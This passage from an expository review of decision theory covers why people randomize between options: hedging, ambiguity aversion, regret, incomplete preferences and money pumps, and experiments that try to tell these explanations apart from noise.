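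With these functions and odds in steps of ten percentage points, the agent would mix at sure amounts from about $5 to $16, and the gamble's share would fall as the sure amount rose. The students' ranges were narrower on average, but their answers had the same pattern. However, this f exaggerates every probability between 0 and 1, whereas economists more commonly use a version that exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones. With that version, the agent loses more value by giving up certainty, so mixing a sure payment with the gamble is less attractive.

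Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, developed a test for convex preferences that doesn't require choosing a formula. They applied it to an experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues in which 103 people chose mixtures of 37 pairs of gambles. For 100 of them, a stable ranking that respects dominance fits every choice. Requiring the ranking to be convex as well ruled out none of those 100, so the result is weaker support for convexity than it may seem.

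The fit is much worse if the ranking must also be risk-averse. Only 20 people's choices then fit any stable ranking, and 19 people's fit a convex one. Even when Quah and Tang ignored up to two choices per person, these numbers rose only to 72 and 57. Convex preferences could describe nearly everyone in this experiment, but only if many of them had some taste for risk or made several mistakes.

### Hedging against unknown probabilities

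Hedging can also appeal to an agent that satisfies EU theory whenever it knows the odds but dislikes not knowing them. Economists call this dislike ambiguity aversion, and Daniel Ellsberg described choices of this kind in 1961. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) tested a version with two boxes of 100 balls. One box contained 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other contained green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Students bet on white, green or yellow and won $10 if the ball drawn from the relevant box was that colour.

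Many people bet on white, although no single belief about the second box can justify this. The probabilities of green and yellow add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more, which is better than white's 49 percent. The choice makes sense if people judge each bet by the worst possible contents of the box, as a common model of ambiguity aversion assumes. A bet on green always wins if all the balls are green and never wins if they are all yellow, and a bet on yellow does the opposite. A bet on white wins 49 percent of the time in both cases. The bets on green, yellow and white therefore have the same structure as A, B and C in the first example.

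Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that people who bet on white could do better by tossing a fair coin and betting on green if it came up heads and on yellow if it came up tails. Whatever the colour of the ball, the coin matches it half the time, so they would win with probability 50 percent instead of 49. Raiffa's argument also implies that an ambiguity-averse agent should strictly prefer the coin to any of the three simple bets. This preference may come entirely from how the agent treats unknown probabilities, so it does not show that the agent has a non-EU ranking of lotteries with known probabilities.

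The order of the coin flip and the draw does not change the overall chance of winning, but it can matter to an agent that evaluates one stage at a time. If the draw comes first, the coin gives a 50 percent chance of winning whichever colour was drawn, so the uncertainty about the box no longer matters. If the coin comes first, the agent is left with a bet on green or on yellow. Each bet has a worst-case chance of zero, so their average is also zero. In Saito's 2015 model, agents differ in how strongly they believe that randomizing removes the effects of uncertainty, so the coin can range from a complete hedge to no hedge at all.

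Kuzmics and colleagues promised to toss the coin after the draw, the order that should make it most attractive as a hedge. Of 54 students who could choose the coin, 26 percent did, about the share we would expect if they had picked among the four options at random. Another 37 percent bet on white, even though the coin gives a better chance of winning whatever the ball's colour.

Another group watched two short videos before choosing. One explained that the coin gives a 50 percent chance for either ball. The other explained that the odds are unknown again once the coin has landed. In this group, 55 percent chose the coin and 23 percent chose white. When students watched similar videos but had no coin option, 58 percent chose white.

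The difference between 58 and 23 percent suggests that many people who avoid unknown odds will accept a coin as a hedge once they understand it. But Kuzmics and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their data. The coin's popularity alone is not evidence of ambiguity aversion either, because someone who thinks green and yellow are equally likely should also prefer the coin to white. Several earlier experiments found that few people chose the coin, and that people did not seem to care whether the toss came before or after the draw.

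### After the coin has landed

Hedging is hard to carry out if the agent can change its mind after the toss. Suppose the agent in the first example tosses a coin between A and B, and the coin selects A. If the agent now considers only what it can still get, A is worth 2, C is worth 4 and another toss is worth 6. It should therefore toss again, and do the same after every toss. If it has no time for another toss, it should switch to C. Either way, it never accepts the coin's result, although the toss was attractive only as part of a plan to do so.

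Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) point out in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that the problem looks even worse when the agent strictly prefers one of the two options, because it would then never settle for the other. Kuzmics and colleagues describe the same problem for ambiguity-averse people, who may toss a coin repeatedly and end up betting on white.

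Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, distinguish two ways to avoid this. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. In the example, it would expect to abandon the toss, so it would take C immediately. A resolute agent decides on a plan at the start and follows it, so it gets the mixture.

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) defended following the plan with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because he has already had his chance.

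Machina's point is that the mother's preferences after the toss should take account of the risk that Benjamin has already faced. The same reasoning works for the agent with two scores. After the coin selects A, the agent evaluates each possible action as part of the whole original lottery, including the half chance that the coin would have selected B:

| Action after the coin selects A | Whole lottery | Expected scores | Value |
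|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | Half A, half B | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| Toss again | One quarter A, three quarters B | 4 and 8 | 4 |
| Switch to C | Half C, half B | 3 and 7 | 3 |
| Switch to B | B for certain | 2 and 10 | 2 |

Keeping A is best, so the agent has no reason to toss again.

The disagreement is about consequentialism, which in this debate means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's argument that the objection assumes this principle. Under the independence axiom, what would happen in one branch of a lottery does not affect which option is better in another. Consequentialism applies the same separation to choices over time, and an agent that rejects independence has no obvious reason to accept it. However, Dekel and colleagues show that Machina's approach, which rejects consequentialism, conflicts with backward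 induction, the usual method of solving a sequence of decisions by starting with the last one.

They also discuss agents that keep the separation but do not reduce a two-stage gamble to its final probabilities. Such an agent replaces each branch with that branch's value before evaluating the toss, so a coin toss between A and B, each worth 2, is worth only 2. The agent therefore has no reason to hedge and no urge to toss again, which removes the inconsistency.

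Machina's story is persuasive partly because it is about fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a similar case and argue that a chance of receiving something can be valuable in itself. On this view, Benjamin did get something from the toss, and a second toss would give him more than his share. A lone investor who has tossed a coin between two gambles has no one else to treat fairly, so it is less clear why the branch that did not happen should still matter. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that it is not irrational for the branch to matter if the agent values its prospects for their own sake, not only for their possible outcomes.

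Many people do not behave like the mother, even when fairness is at stake. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, asked people to divide ten blue lottery tickets between two recipients, one of whom already had all ten red tickets. Most gave all the blue tickets to the other recipient, which made the chances equal. When they learned that the winning ticket was blue, most wanted to divide the blue tickets equally instead. That revision gives the recipient with the red tickets a 75 percent chance of winning overall.

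About 40 percent of participants strictly preferred to commit to their first division, and about 30 percent strictly preferred to stay free to change it. Those who tended to revise their decision were especially likely to want that freedom. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude was a steady preference for the simple rule of equalizing whatever chances remain, rather than a failure to carry out a plan for the overall odds. This is evidence against Machina's reply as a general description of how people share chances with others, but the experiment did not test people hedging between gambles for themselves.

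Under Machina's reply, an agent can follow the coin without outside enforcement, but only if it remembers the toss, its odds and what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and lets those facts guide its choice. An agent that forgets or ignores them needs an outside commitment, such as a person or machine that acts on the result before the agent can reconsider. Kuzmics and colleagues provided one by placing the bet themselves according to the coin, whereas the people in Levitt's study could ignore the toss.

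## Regret and incomplete preferences as explanations

A hedging agent can rank every option, and it ranks the mixture highest. People may also toss a coin because they dislike finding out that they chose wrong, or because they cannot say which option is better.

### Regret in hindsight

Regret here means the payment that the best available action would have given in the state that occurred, minus the payment the agent received. Suppose that A pays 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while B pays nothing in state 1 and 6 in state 2. An agent that picks A has a regret of 6 if state 2 occurs, and one that picks B has a regret of 10 if state 1 occurs. An agent that has no idea how likely the states are might follow the minimax-regret rule, which minimizes the largest possible regret. If this agent can't randomize, it picks A.

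It can do better by choosing A with probability a and B otherwise. Its expected regret is then

10(1 − a) in state 1, and 6a in state 2.

Increasing a lowers the expected regret in state 1 and raises it in state 2, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at a = 0.625. Expected regret is then 3.75 in both states, whereas always choosing A has a worst-case regret of 6.

The agent gains from mixing only because it looks at the worst case. If it knows the probabilities of the states and cares about average regret, it has no reason to mix. Average regret is the expected payment of the best action in hindsight minus the expected payment the agent receives. The agent cannot change the first term, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing the expected payment.

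Choosing A 62.5 percent of the time doesn't prove that someone follows the minimax rule. Someone who thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.375 expects 3.75 from either action, so they are indifferent and could choose in any proportion. Adding 1 to both of B's payments distinguishes the two cases. The indifferent person now always chooses B, while the minimax agent still chooses A about 56 percent of the time.

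The argument for mixing also depends on when the agent measures its regret. The figure of 3.75 is an average over the coin's two results, and the agent never experiences it. After the coin lands, the agent holds either A, with a possible regret of 6, or B, with a possible regret of 10. If it considers the worst case only then, the toss has an average worst-case regret of 0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 10 = 7.5, which is worse than the 6 from choosing A. Changing the odds does not help, because an average of 6 and 10 cannot be below 6.

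Ambiguity-averse agents face the same problem with Raiffa's coin. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) develops a theory in which tossing a coin before the state is settled makes the agent worse off, because it gives the agent more events to think about. It is less clear whether people care if the coin is tossed before or after the state is settled. *Randomization preference and the reversal of order axiom* (Calford, 2026) reports a strong preference for randomization in an experiment on unknown odds. But the results did not fit expected utility, Raiffa's argument or the newer theories in which the order matters, and many choices violated dominance.

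### Responsibility for the choice

A coin toss could still reduce regret after the coin lands if people feel worse about a bad result they chose than about one decided by a toss. Suppose regret counts half as much when a toss decides the outcome. The most regret the agent could feel after a toss is then 5, half of the 10 it might lose by ending up with B. That is less than the 6 it might feel after choosing A itself.

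This is roughly how Dwenger and colleagues interpret their experiments with vouchers and their data on university applications. Their theory of responsibility aversion is meant to explain why people choose a lottery between two prizes when they could have either one for certain. Unlike hedging, it also gives people a reason to prefer a coin toss to varying their own answers, even when both produce the same probabilities, because varying the answers is still their own doing.

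Economists and psychologists do not always separate responsibility from regret. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the proposal by Dwenger and colleagues as a desire to minimize regret. Vravosinos, in *Regret blame and division of responsibility in games*, treats responsibility as central to regret and as something people can share. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) lists responsibility aversion, regret and decision avoidance as separate psychological explanations of randomizing. Someone who will never learn what the other option would have paid has less reason to accept a coin flip to avoid regret, but should still accept it if they only want to avoid deciding.

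One objection is that a person who decides to toss a coin is responsible for that decision. *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) defends the coin toss by arguing that it reduces regret in a way that other methods of making an arbitrary choice do not. If so, tossing a coin can be rational even for someone who could just as easily pick an option at random in their head. But the benefit depends on the person's psychology, because someone who blames themselves for trusting the coin would not get it.

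### What regret predicts

Heydari (2024), in *Regret, responsibility, and randomization*, formally models a person choosing among acts, each of which specifies a payment for every possible state. The person wants to randomize because it reduces both responsibility and regret once the state is known. The model can also produce choice overload, in which a larger selection makes choosing harder or less satisfying.

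In the minimax example, adding an option can change the agent's mixture even if the agent never chooses that option. Suppose the agent can also choose C, which loses 20 in state 1 and pays 12 in state 2. C is now the best action in state 2, so A's regret there rises from 6 to 12 and B's rises from 0 to 6. C has a regret of 30 in state 1, which is too large for the agent to give it any probability. The best mixture now chooses A only 25 percent of the time and B the other 75 percent, with an expected regret of 7.5 in either state.

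Adding C doubles B's probability, from 37.5 to 75 percent, which violates regularity. The hedging model also allows violations of regularity, but not this one. A hedging agent has a fixed ranking of lotteries, so if its best mixture leaves out C, that mixture was already the best one before C was added (apart from ties).

Regret also depends on whether two options tend to pay off together. Hoelzemann and Loewenfeld (2025), in *Experimental Design and Preregistration*, designed an experiment around this prediction. In their model, people who have seen the outcome partly feel that they should have known it in advance. If they chose probabilities instead of a single option, they judge their decision by those probabilities, so someone who gave the winning option a 60 percent chance thinks they decided fairly well, even if the computer selected the other one.

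One task offers a bet that pays 180 pence or nothing, with equal probability, and a better bet that pays 184 or 4. Participants use a slider to set their chance of getting each bet. When both bets pay their high amounts in the same states, the better bet always pays 4 pence more, so choosing it cannot cause regret. When they pay their high amounts in opposite states, the better bet pays 176 pence less half the time. In a third arrangement, the bets are independent.

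Suppose a person minimizes average regret plus 1/2000 of average squared regret, so that large regrets count for more. This person gives the better bet a 100 percent chance when the bets pay together, 77 percent when they are independent and 65 percent when they pay in opposite states. Hoelzemann and Loewenfeld predict the same order. The hedging model predicts 100 percent every time, because one bet dominates the other. Classical regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden and, separately, Bell proposed in 1982, also predicts no mixing here, so the prediction of mixing depends on the idea that people judge the mixture itself. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Regret and preferences for randomization*, lists the experiment as completed but gives no results.

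Regret could explain why the students in *Stable Randomization* mixed with a dominated bet, since the worse bet sometimes won when the better one lost. It could also explain mixing with sure amounts, which cautious expected utility cannot. When the choice is between a sure x dollars and the gamble from *Ranges of Randomization*, which pays $20 or nothing, the minimax agent chooses the gamble with probability (20 − x)/20, or 60 percent when the sure amount is $8. This probability falls as the sure amount rises, as it did for most of the students. However, the rule predicts mixing at every amount between $0 and $20, while the students' ranges covered about half the rows on average. The rule also doesn't use the odds, which the students knew.

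*Does correlation matter in probability matching?* (2024) varied the correlation between gambles and found that theories in which correlation makes no difference explain little. It attributes most of the randomization to people wrongly thinking they can hedge. That explanation makes much the same prediction as regret, since options that pay in opposite states also look like a chance to diversify.

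Evidence from ordinary choices between gambles is less favourable to regret. *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2026) found that correlation affected subjects' combined choices in the opposite direction to regret theory's prediction, and that a minority of subjects was responsible for the pattern. This doesn't refute a theory about mixtures, but makes it harder to assume that people generally choose so as to avoid regret.

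Experimenters could separate regret from mistaken hedging by changing what people learn after they choose. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) defines regret as the gap between what a person gets and what they believe they would have got by choosing differently. On this definition, hiding the result of the rejected option can change how much regret a person expects, but it should have no effect on someone who mistakenly thinks that mixing raises their chance of winning.

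### When no option is better

An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked. Economists often represent such preferences with a set U of utility functions that must all agree:

p is at least as good as q if and only if EU_u(p) ≥ EU_u(q) for every u in U.

Incomplete preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function gives it at least as much expected utility. If the functions disagree, the agent does not rank the pair. Robert Aumann studied expected utility without the completeness axiom in 1962. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that preferences can be represented this way if they satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable form of continuity. An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences and still satisfy independence.

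Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, write that many experts, including von Neumann and Morgenstern and Aumann, see nothing irrational in incomplete preferences. Ok and Tserenjigmid call choices rational if they maximize some preference relation, complete or not, so an agent that chooses randomly can be fully rational. But choices that fit a random utility model are not necessarily rational. They imagine a politician who, each time they express an opinion, acts as a committed Republican or a committed socialist with equal probability. A random utility model fits this politician perfectly, but most people would call the behaviour inconsistent.

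Being unable to rank two options is different from finding them equally good. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell describe someone who has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If "no preference" meant "equally good", all three pizzas would have the same utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

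The sweetening test uses the same idea. In the hedging example, option A scores 10 and 2 on two utility functions, and option B scores 2 and 10. An agent that requires both functions to agree cannot rank them. Adding one point to each of A's scores gives a new option, A+, which scores 11 and 3. A+ is clearly better than A, but B still has the higher second score, so the agent cannot rank A+ and B either. An agent that averages the scores is indifferent between A and B because it values both at 6. It values A+ at 7 and should always choose it over B.

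The improvement has to be small, because if A gained 8 points on each score, it would have 18 and 10 and be at least as good as B on both. But a small improvement may also fail to change the choices of an agent that is indifferent and noisy. Under the logit rule with a temperature of 5, the agent that averages the scores picks A+ over B only 55 percent of the time.

Offering the agent a choice between A+ and A helps separate the explanations. The noisy agent again chooses A+ only 55 percent of the time, because the gap is still one point, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences always chooses it. This test would not rule out noise that grows with the difficulty of the choice, because A+ and A are much easier to compare than A+ and B.

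True indifference is probably common enough to make the test necessary. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people in St Andrews select as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. People who selected everything on a menu could receive a random item from it, so they had reason to select everything only if they thought all the items equally good. For 100 of the subjects, a complete ranking fitted at least 70 percent of the choices, and 83 percent of these rankings included at least one tie. The incentive design relies on the assumption that subjects maximize a utility function, so someone who selected two items because they could not compare them might also appear indifferent.

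### Why incompleteness does not recommend a coin

An agent that cannot rank A and B may choose either one or toss a coin, but it has no reason to prefer the coin toss. A fair coin toss between A and B scores 6 on both functions. This is worse than A on the first function and better on the second, and the reverse is true for B, so the agent cannot rank the coin toss against either option.

This holds for any pair and any odds. Under each utility function, the mixture's value is a weighted average of the values of A and B, so the mixture can beat A under every function only if B does too. In that case, the agent already prefers B to A. Incompleteness therefore allows randomizing but does not create a strict preference for it.

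Incomplete preferences may even allow an agent to pay for the toss. Suppose the fee lowers both scores by one point. The mixture now scores 5 and 5, which still beats A on the second score and B on the first. Since neither option beats the mixture on both scores, the agent may buy it. This would be a mistake only if the agent could toss its own coin for free, because the free mixture scores 6 and 6. This weakens the evidence from Agranov and Ortoleva's students who paid a token for a coin flip. Their payments conflict with random expected utility, but students might also have paid because they could not rank the gambles and did not think of randomizing for free.

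Incomplete preferences are a natural explanation for the ranges in *Ranges of Randomization*. Someone whose utility functions value the $20 gamble at anything from $5.30 to $11.90 cannot rank it against a sure amount in between, and may give each option some probability. But the theory does not determine those probabilities, so it does not explain why most students steadily reduced the gamble's probability as the sure amount rose.

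*Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that an agent that systematically randomizes between options it can't compare may make a chain of decisions that loses money. Suppose the agent owns A+ and is offered a swap for B, then a swap of B for A. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it keeps A+ with probability 1/2 and ends with B or A with probability 1/4 each. Its expected scores are 8.5 and 4.5. Keeping A+ with probability 3/4 and taking B with probability 1/4 would have given it higher expected scores of 8.75 and 4.75.

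Danan's remedy is to choose an option deliberately. For example, an agent that always keeps what it has when it can't rank an offer will never go from A+ to A. Randomizing between equally good options doesn't lead to this loss, because an agent that finds A and B equally good prefers A+ to B and refuses to swap A+ for B.

### How caution creates a preference for mixing

To get a strict preference for mixing, we have to add a rule for deciding between unranked options. The rule extends the agent's incomplete preferences to a complete ranking, called a completion, without reversing any comparison the agent already made. The same incomplete preferences can have completions that differ on whether mixing is better. If the agent averages the two scores, A, B and the mixture are all worth 6, so it is indifferent. If it uses the lower score, as the hedging agent did, it strictly prefers the mixture.

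Cautious expected utility, which values a lottery at the lowest of several certainty equivalents, is one such completion. Suppose that an agent takes a sure payment whenever its utility functions do not all agree that the lottery is at least as good. It accepts lottery p over a sure x only if

v⁻¹(E_p[v]) ≥ x for every v in its set,

or in other words, only if the lowest certainty equivalent is at least x. That lowest amount is where the agent switches from the lottery to the sure payment, so it is the lottery's value. Ranking all lotteries by these values gives cautious expected utility.

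In the earlier example with two lotteries, the agent can't rank p, q and their best mixture against one another until it adopts the cautious rule. It then strictly prefers the mixture.

Hedging and incompleteness therefore overlap as explanations. *Deliberate Randomization under Risk* (Loseto and Lucia, 2023) shows that convex preferences in general have a similar representation, in which actions are ranked by their lowest evaluation across a set of utility functions. It also shows that someone with only two utility functions never needs to mix more than two actions. Choices that fit this kind of representation could come from someone with a settled taste for mixtures, or from someone who cannot decide between several utility functions and chooses cautiously. Both would strictly prefer the mixture, so the sweetening test does not distinguish them.

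### Money pumps and choice rules

The swaps from A+ to B to A form a money pump, a series of individually acceptable choices that leaves an agent worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which each choice seems to serve a person's concerns but the series does not. Critics argue that incomplete preferences make an agent vulnerable because it has no objection to either swap. An agent with complete, transitive preferences would refuse at least one of them.

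However, an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to accept both swaps. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen distinguishes pumps that an agent must follow, given its preferences, from those it may follow, and proposes a rule that avoids both. Under this rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans. At each point, it may follow any plan that is acceptable by its current preferences and was not worse than another available plan at an earlier point.

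At the start of the example, the agent can plan to keep A+, swap it for B and stop, or make both swaps and end with A. The rule excludes the last plan because it is worse than keeping A+. The other two are acceptable. If the agent takes B and is then offered A, the rule excludes A because A+ was available earlier, even though the agent's preferences do not rank A and B. The agent may therefore toss a coin between A+ and B at the start, but not between B and A afterwards.

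Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another available plan. The proof allows incomplete and even intransitive preferences, but not cycles in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. The agent's preferences must also stay the same, and it must foresee the choices it will face. If it picks the best plan at each point, the probability of an event must not depend on what it plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice does not need that condition.

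*Why Not Subagents?* reaches the opposite conclusion. According to Petersen, it assumes that the agent looks only one step ahead and leaves its current position only for something it strictly prefers. Such an agent can miss a gain. If it owns A and could swap A for B and then B for A+, it refuses the first swap because it does not prefer B to A. An agent that compares whole plans can reach A+.

Wentworth replied that the rule may in effect complete the agent's preferences at the start, because once the agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as though it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. Another commenter considered an agent that chooses between A and B and can later trade B for A+. If the agent foresees the trade, it always chooses B first, even though it does not rank B above A.

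Petersen answers that choosing an option does not mean preferring it. From A, A+ and B, the agent might choose B today and A+ tomorrow. These choices could reflect indifference between A+ and B, but an indifferent agent should always choose B+, a slightly improved B, from a menu of A+, B and B+. An agent with incomplete preferences may still choose A+, so no single complete ranking describes its choices from both menus.

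Petersen accepts that some completion can occur when unexpected options appear. If the agent gives up A+ for B and then receives an unexpected offer of A, an extended version of the rule makes it keep B, although it does not rank B above A. But this effect is limited. Suppose the options fall into separate groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups. If preferences are transitive and no chance events intervene, the agent can always choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are groups.

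Petersen and Wentworth disagree partly about which choices matter. Petersen was motivated by a proposal for AI agents that lack preferences about when they shut down, and Wentworth objected that an agent's behavior after it has chosen a plan is what matters for this purpose. Petersen's result shows that an agent can avoid dominated plans without a complete ranking, but an observer who sees only the later choices could mistake commitment to a plan for a strict preference. A fair sweetening test therefore needs new choices in which the agent has not already given up something better.

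The table compares each explanation's predictions about two options that an agent sometimes randomizes between. "Incompleteness" assumes no added rule, such as caution, and "noise" means random utility.

| Test | Hedging | Regret | Incompleteness | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a mixture | Can strictly prefer it | Can strictly prefer it, if they judge the mixture or feel less responsible | May accept it, but never strictly prefers it | No stable preference for it |
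| Improve one option slightly | Usually keeps mixing | Usually keeps mixing, with different odds | May still choose either | Chooses the improved option slightly more often |
| Make one option dominate the other | Stops mixing | May keep mixing if the worse option sometimes pays more | Always chooses the better option | May choose the worse option if noise affects each option separately |
| Make the options pay in opposite states, with the same odds | No change | More mixing | No change | No change |
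| Add an option that the agent never chooses | No change | Can change the odds | No change in which options are acceptable | No change |

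## Experiments that separate hedging, incompleteness and noise

Most of the experiments described so far show that people randomize, but several explanations fit the results. More recent studies compare these explanations directly. Some measure how close two gambles are in value, since noise should cause more switching between close options. Others check whether people who build a mixture still want it when they see it again, as they should if they were hedging.

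### Were the hard questions just close calls?

Students in Agranov and Ortoleva's 2017 study switched mostly on the hard questions, and differences in expected utility seemed to explain little of the switching. Agranov and Ortoleva took this as evidence against noise. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues argue in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025) that the study couldn't separate the difficulty of a question from the closeness of its two gambles. The gambles differed by 15 to 60 tokens on average in an easy question and by at most 7.25 tokens in a hard one, with no questions in between.

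The overlap probably came from how Agranov and Ortoleva chose their questions. They called a question easy if most people in a pretest quickly picked the same gamble, and hard if people were slow and evenly divided. But people are also slow and divided when two options are almost equally good. The original statistical analysis included both the easy and hard labels and the difference in expected utility. Because the labels already captured most of that difference, the analysis could not show whether closeness in value mattered.

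Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that students switched less when the gap in expected utility was larger. This removes one argument against noise, but it doesn't show that small gaps cause the switching. The questions form two clusters, hard ones with small gaps and others with large gaps, so any other feature specific to the hard questions would fit the data equally well.

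As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge, simple noise models still can't explain why hardly anyone switches between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103. Random expected utility avoids this problem, and so does the moderate utility model of He and Natenzon (2024), in which the probability of choosing p over q is

P(p over q) = F( [u(p) − u(q)] / d(p, q) )

F is an increasing function and d measures how different the two options are. Two sure payments are very similar, so d is small and the agent almost always chooses the one with higher utility, even if the gap is small. Two gambles with very different prizes have a large d, so noise affects the choice more for the same gap in utility.

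The reanalysis covers only the questions that students saw at spaced intervals. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept the switching between consecutive repeats as convincing evidence that some people want to randomize when the opportunity is obvious. However, they warn that announcing the repeats may have encouraged students to vary their answers. They also doubt that the faster second and third answers show planning, since people speed up as they become familiar with a question.

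### Comparing switching with the mixtures people request

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then ran an experiment with 103 students in Zurich. Quah and Tang later tested the mixtures from this experiment for convexity. The students chose from each of 37 pairs of gambles four times, with other questions in between. Seven pairs came from the 2017 study and 30 were new, mostly with intermediate differences in value. The researchers used the students' answers to 20 further questions to estimate each person's utility function separately from the choices they wanted to explain.

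Next, the students saw each pair again with five urns. Each urn held four balls, and each ball stood for one of the two gambles, so students could choose a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent chance of getting the first gamble. Four repeated choices can produce the same proportions. If people switch between gambles because they want a particular mixture, the urn they choose should match the proportions in their repeated choices.

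| | Hard pairs from 2017 | Easy pairs from 2017 | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched at least once in four choices | 50.5% | 1.5% | 16.2% |
| Chose an urn with both gambles | 49.3% | 1.5% | 23.9% |

Closeness in expected utility predicted both switching and mixing. People who switched more also tended to choose more mixtures, and the pairs with the most switching also had the most mixing.

However, when students chose a mixed urn for a pair, its proportions matched their own repeated choices for that pair in only 15.2 percent of 945 cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore reject the hypothesis that switching carries out the mixture a person wants.

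Even people who randomize will often miss an exact match by chance. Someone who wants a 50–50 mixture and chooses at random with those odds each time will pick each gamble exactly twice in only 37.5 percent of cases. For a 75–25 mixture, the choices will match exactly in 42 percent of cases. If all the students had randomized this way, about 41 percent of the cases should have matched, far more than the 15 percent that did. When students who had asked for a mixture faced the same two gambles four times without the urns, they should have given the same answer every time in about 25 percent of cases, but they did so in 61 percent.

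This is strong evidence that spaced switching and explicit mixing are different behaviours, but the students may still have had a real desire for the mixtures. Seeing the urns may have given them the idea or made a mixture easier to obtain. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have a similar doubt about the slider study by Feldman and Rehbeck, in which slider positions and repeated choices were correlated. Much of that correlation came from people who chose one end of the slider and then picked the same gamble every time, so it provides little evidence about whether those who mixed on the slider aimed for the same mixture in their repeated choices.

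If both behaviours depend on closeness, they can be correlated even if neither causes the other. But noise alone does not explain why someone would deliberately choose an urn with both gambles in it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that people may hand a choice to a random device after struggling with it for too long. That would be a motive for randomizing, but wanting to stop deliberating is different from preferring the mixture itself.

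### Free coins and costly coins

To test whether closeness causes people to choose a random device, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered 225 people online a free coin toss between the same 37 pairs of gambles. Each person also saw every pair with a 50 percent tax on all the prizes. If a prize of x has utility proportional to x^α, with α above zero, the tax shrinks every gap in expected utility by the same factor:

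gap after tax = (1/2)^α × gap before tax

People chose the coin in 4.7 percent of the untaxed questions and 5.5 percent of the taxed ones. The difference is statistically significant but small. The tax also halved the stakes, so people may have chosen the coin more often because they had less reason to think carefully.

The results for the pairs from the 2017 study fit the closeness explanation poorly. Without the tax, people chose the coin almost as often on easy pairs (4.2 percent) as on hard ones (4.7 percent). With the tax, they chose it more often on easy pairs (8.7 percent) than on hard ones (6.2 percent). Even after the tax, the average payments in an easy pair differed by more than those in any untaxed hard pair.

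Another 221 people faced each of the seven pairs from the 2017 study eight times. Four of the repeats offered a coin flip, which was free or cost 10, 30 or 50 pence. People took the free flip 11.9 percent of the time and a paid one 4.5 percent of the time. Over the four repeats of a pair without a coin, they switched between gambles at least once in 32 percent of cases. People who switched more were not significantly more likely to use the coin.

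The 4.5 percent is a share of choices, not of people. Of the 221 participants, 56, or 25 percent, paid for a coin at least once. In the 2017 study, 29 percent did so, for a fee worth only five cents. A minority paid in both experiments, and the later one shows that they did so rarely. Some of the tosses were probably careless, since people chose the coin 5.2 percent of the time even when one gamble dominated the other.

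Most participants said they had noticed the repeats and tried to answer consistently. Of the 31 who noticed but did not try to be consistent, 12 said they had changed their minds and 10 described hedging or something like it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that some switching is deliberate but that it accounts for only a small part of the choices in their experiments.

They also describe an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2024) that reversed the usual costs. People could pay a small fee to choose their preferred gamble or let a computer pick one at random for free, and 77.7 percent took the free random choice at least once. Many people therefore did not think choosing was worth the fee, as we would expect if they were nearly indifferent. Near-indifference was likely because the experimenters had paired gambles that were close in value for each person.

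Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also try to explain the twenty-copy experiment by Agranov, Healy and Nielsen. They suggest that the students who mixed made noisier choices than others or were closer to indifference, and point out that students mixed less when the options differed more in value. But this does not explain why dominated bets were more popular in twenty copies of a question than in a question asked once.

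### Giving people their own mixtures back

A more direct test is to let people build a mixture and then ask whether they prefer it to its parts. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) ran such a test with 900 people recruited online. In the main version, people saw two lotteries, A and B, and used a slider to choose their preferred mixture in steps of ten percentage points. Later, they saw that mixture, M, beside either A or B and used the slider again.

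Suppose someone with a slider between A and B chooses M, a mixture of 70 percent A and 30 percent B. If they have convex preferences and no noise, they chose M because they liked it more than anything else on the slider. When they are then offered a slider between A and M, they should put all the weight on M, because every mixture of A and M was already available the first time. The same applies to a slider between M and B.

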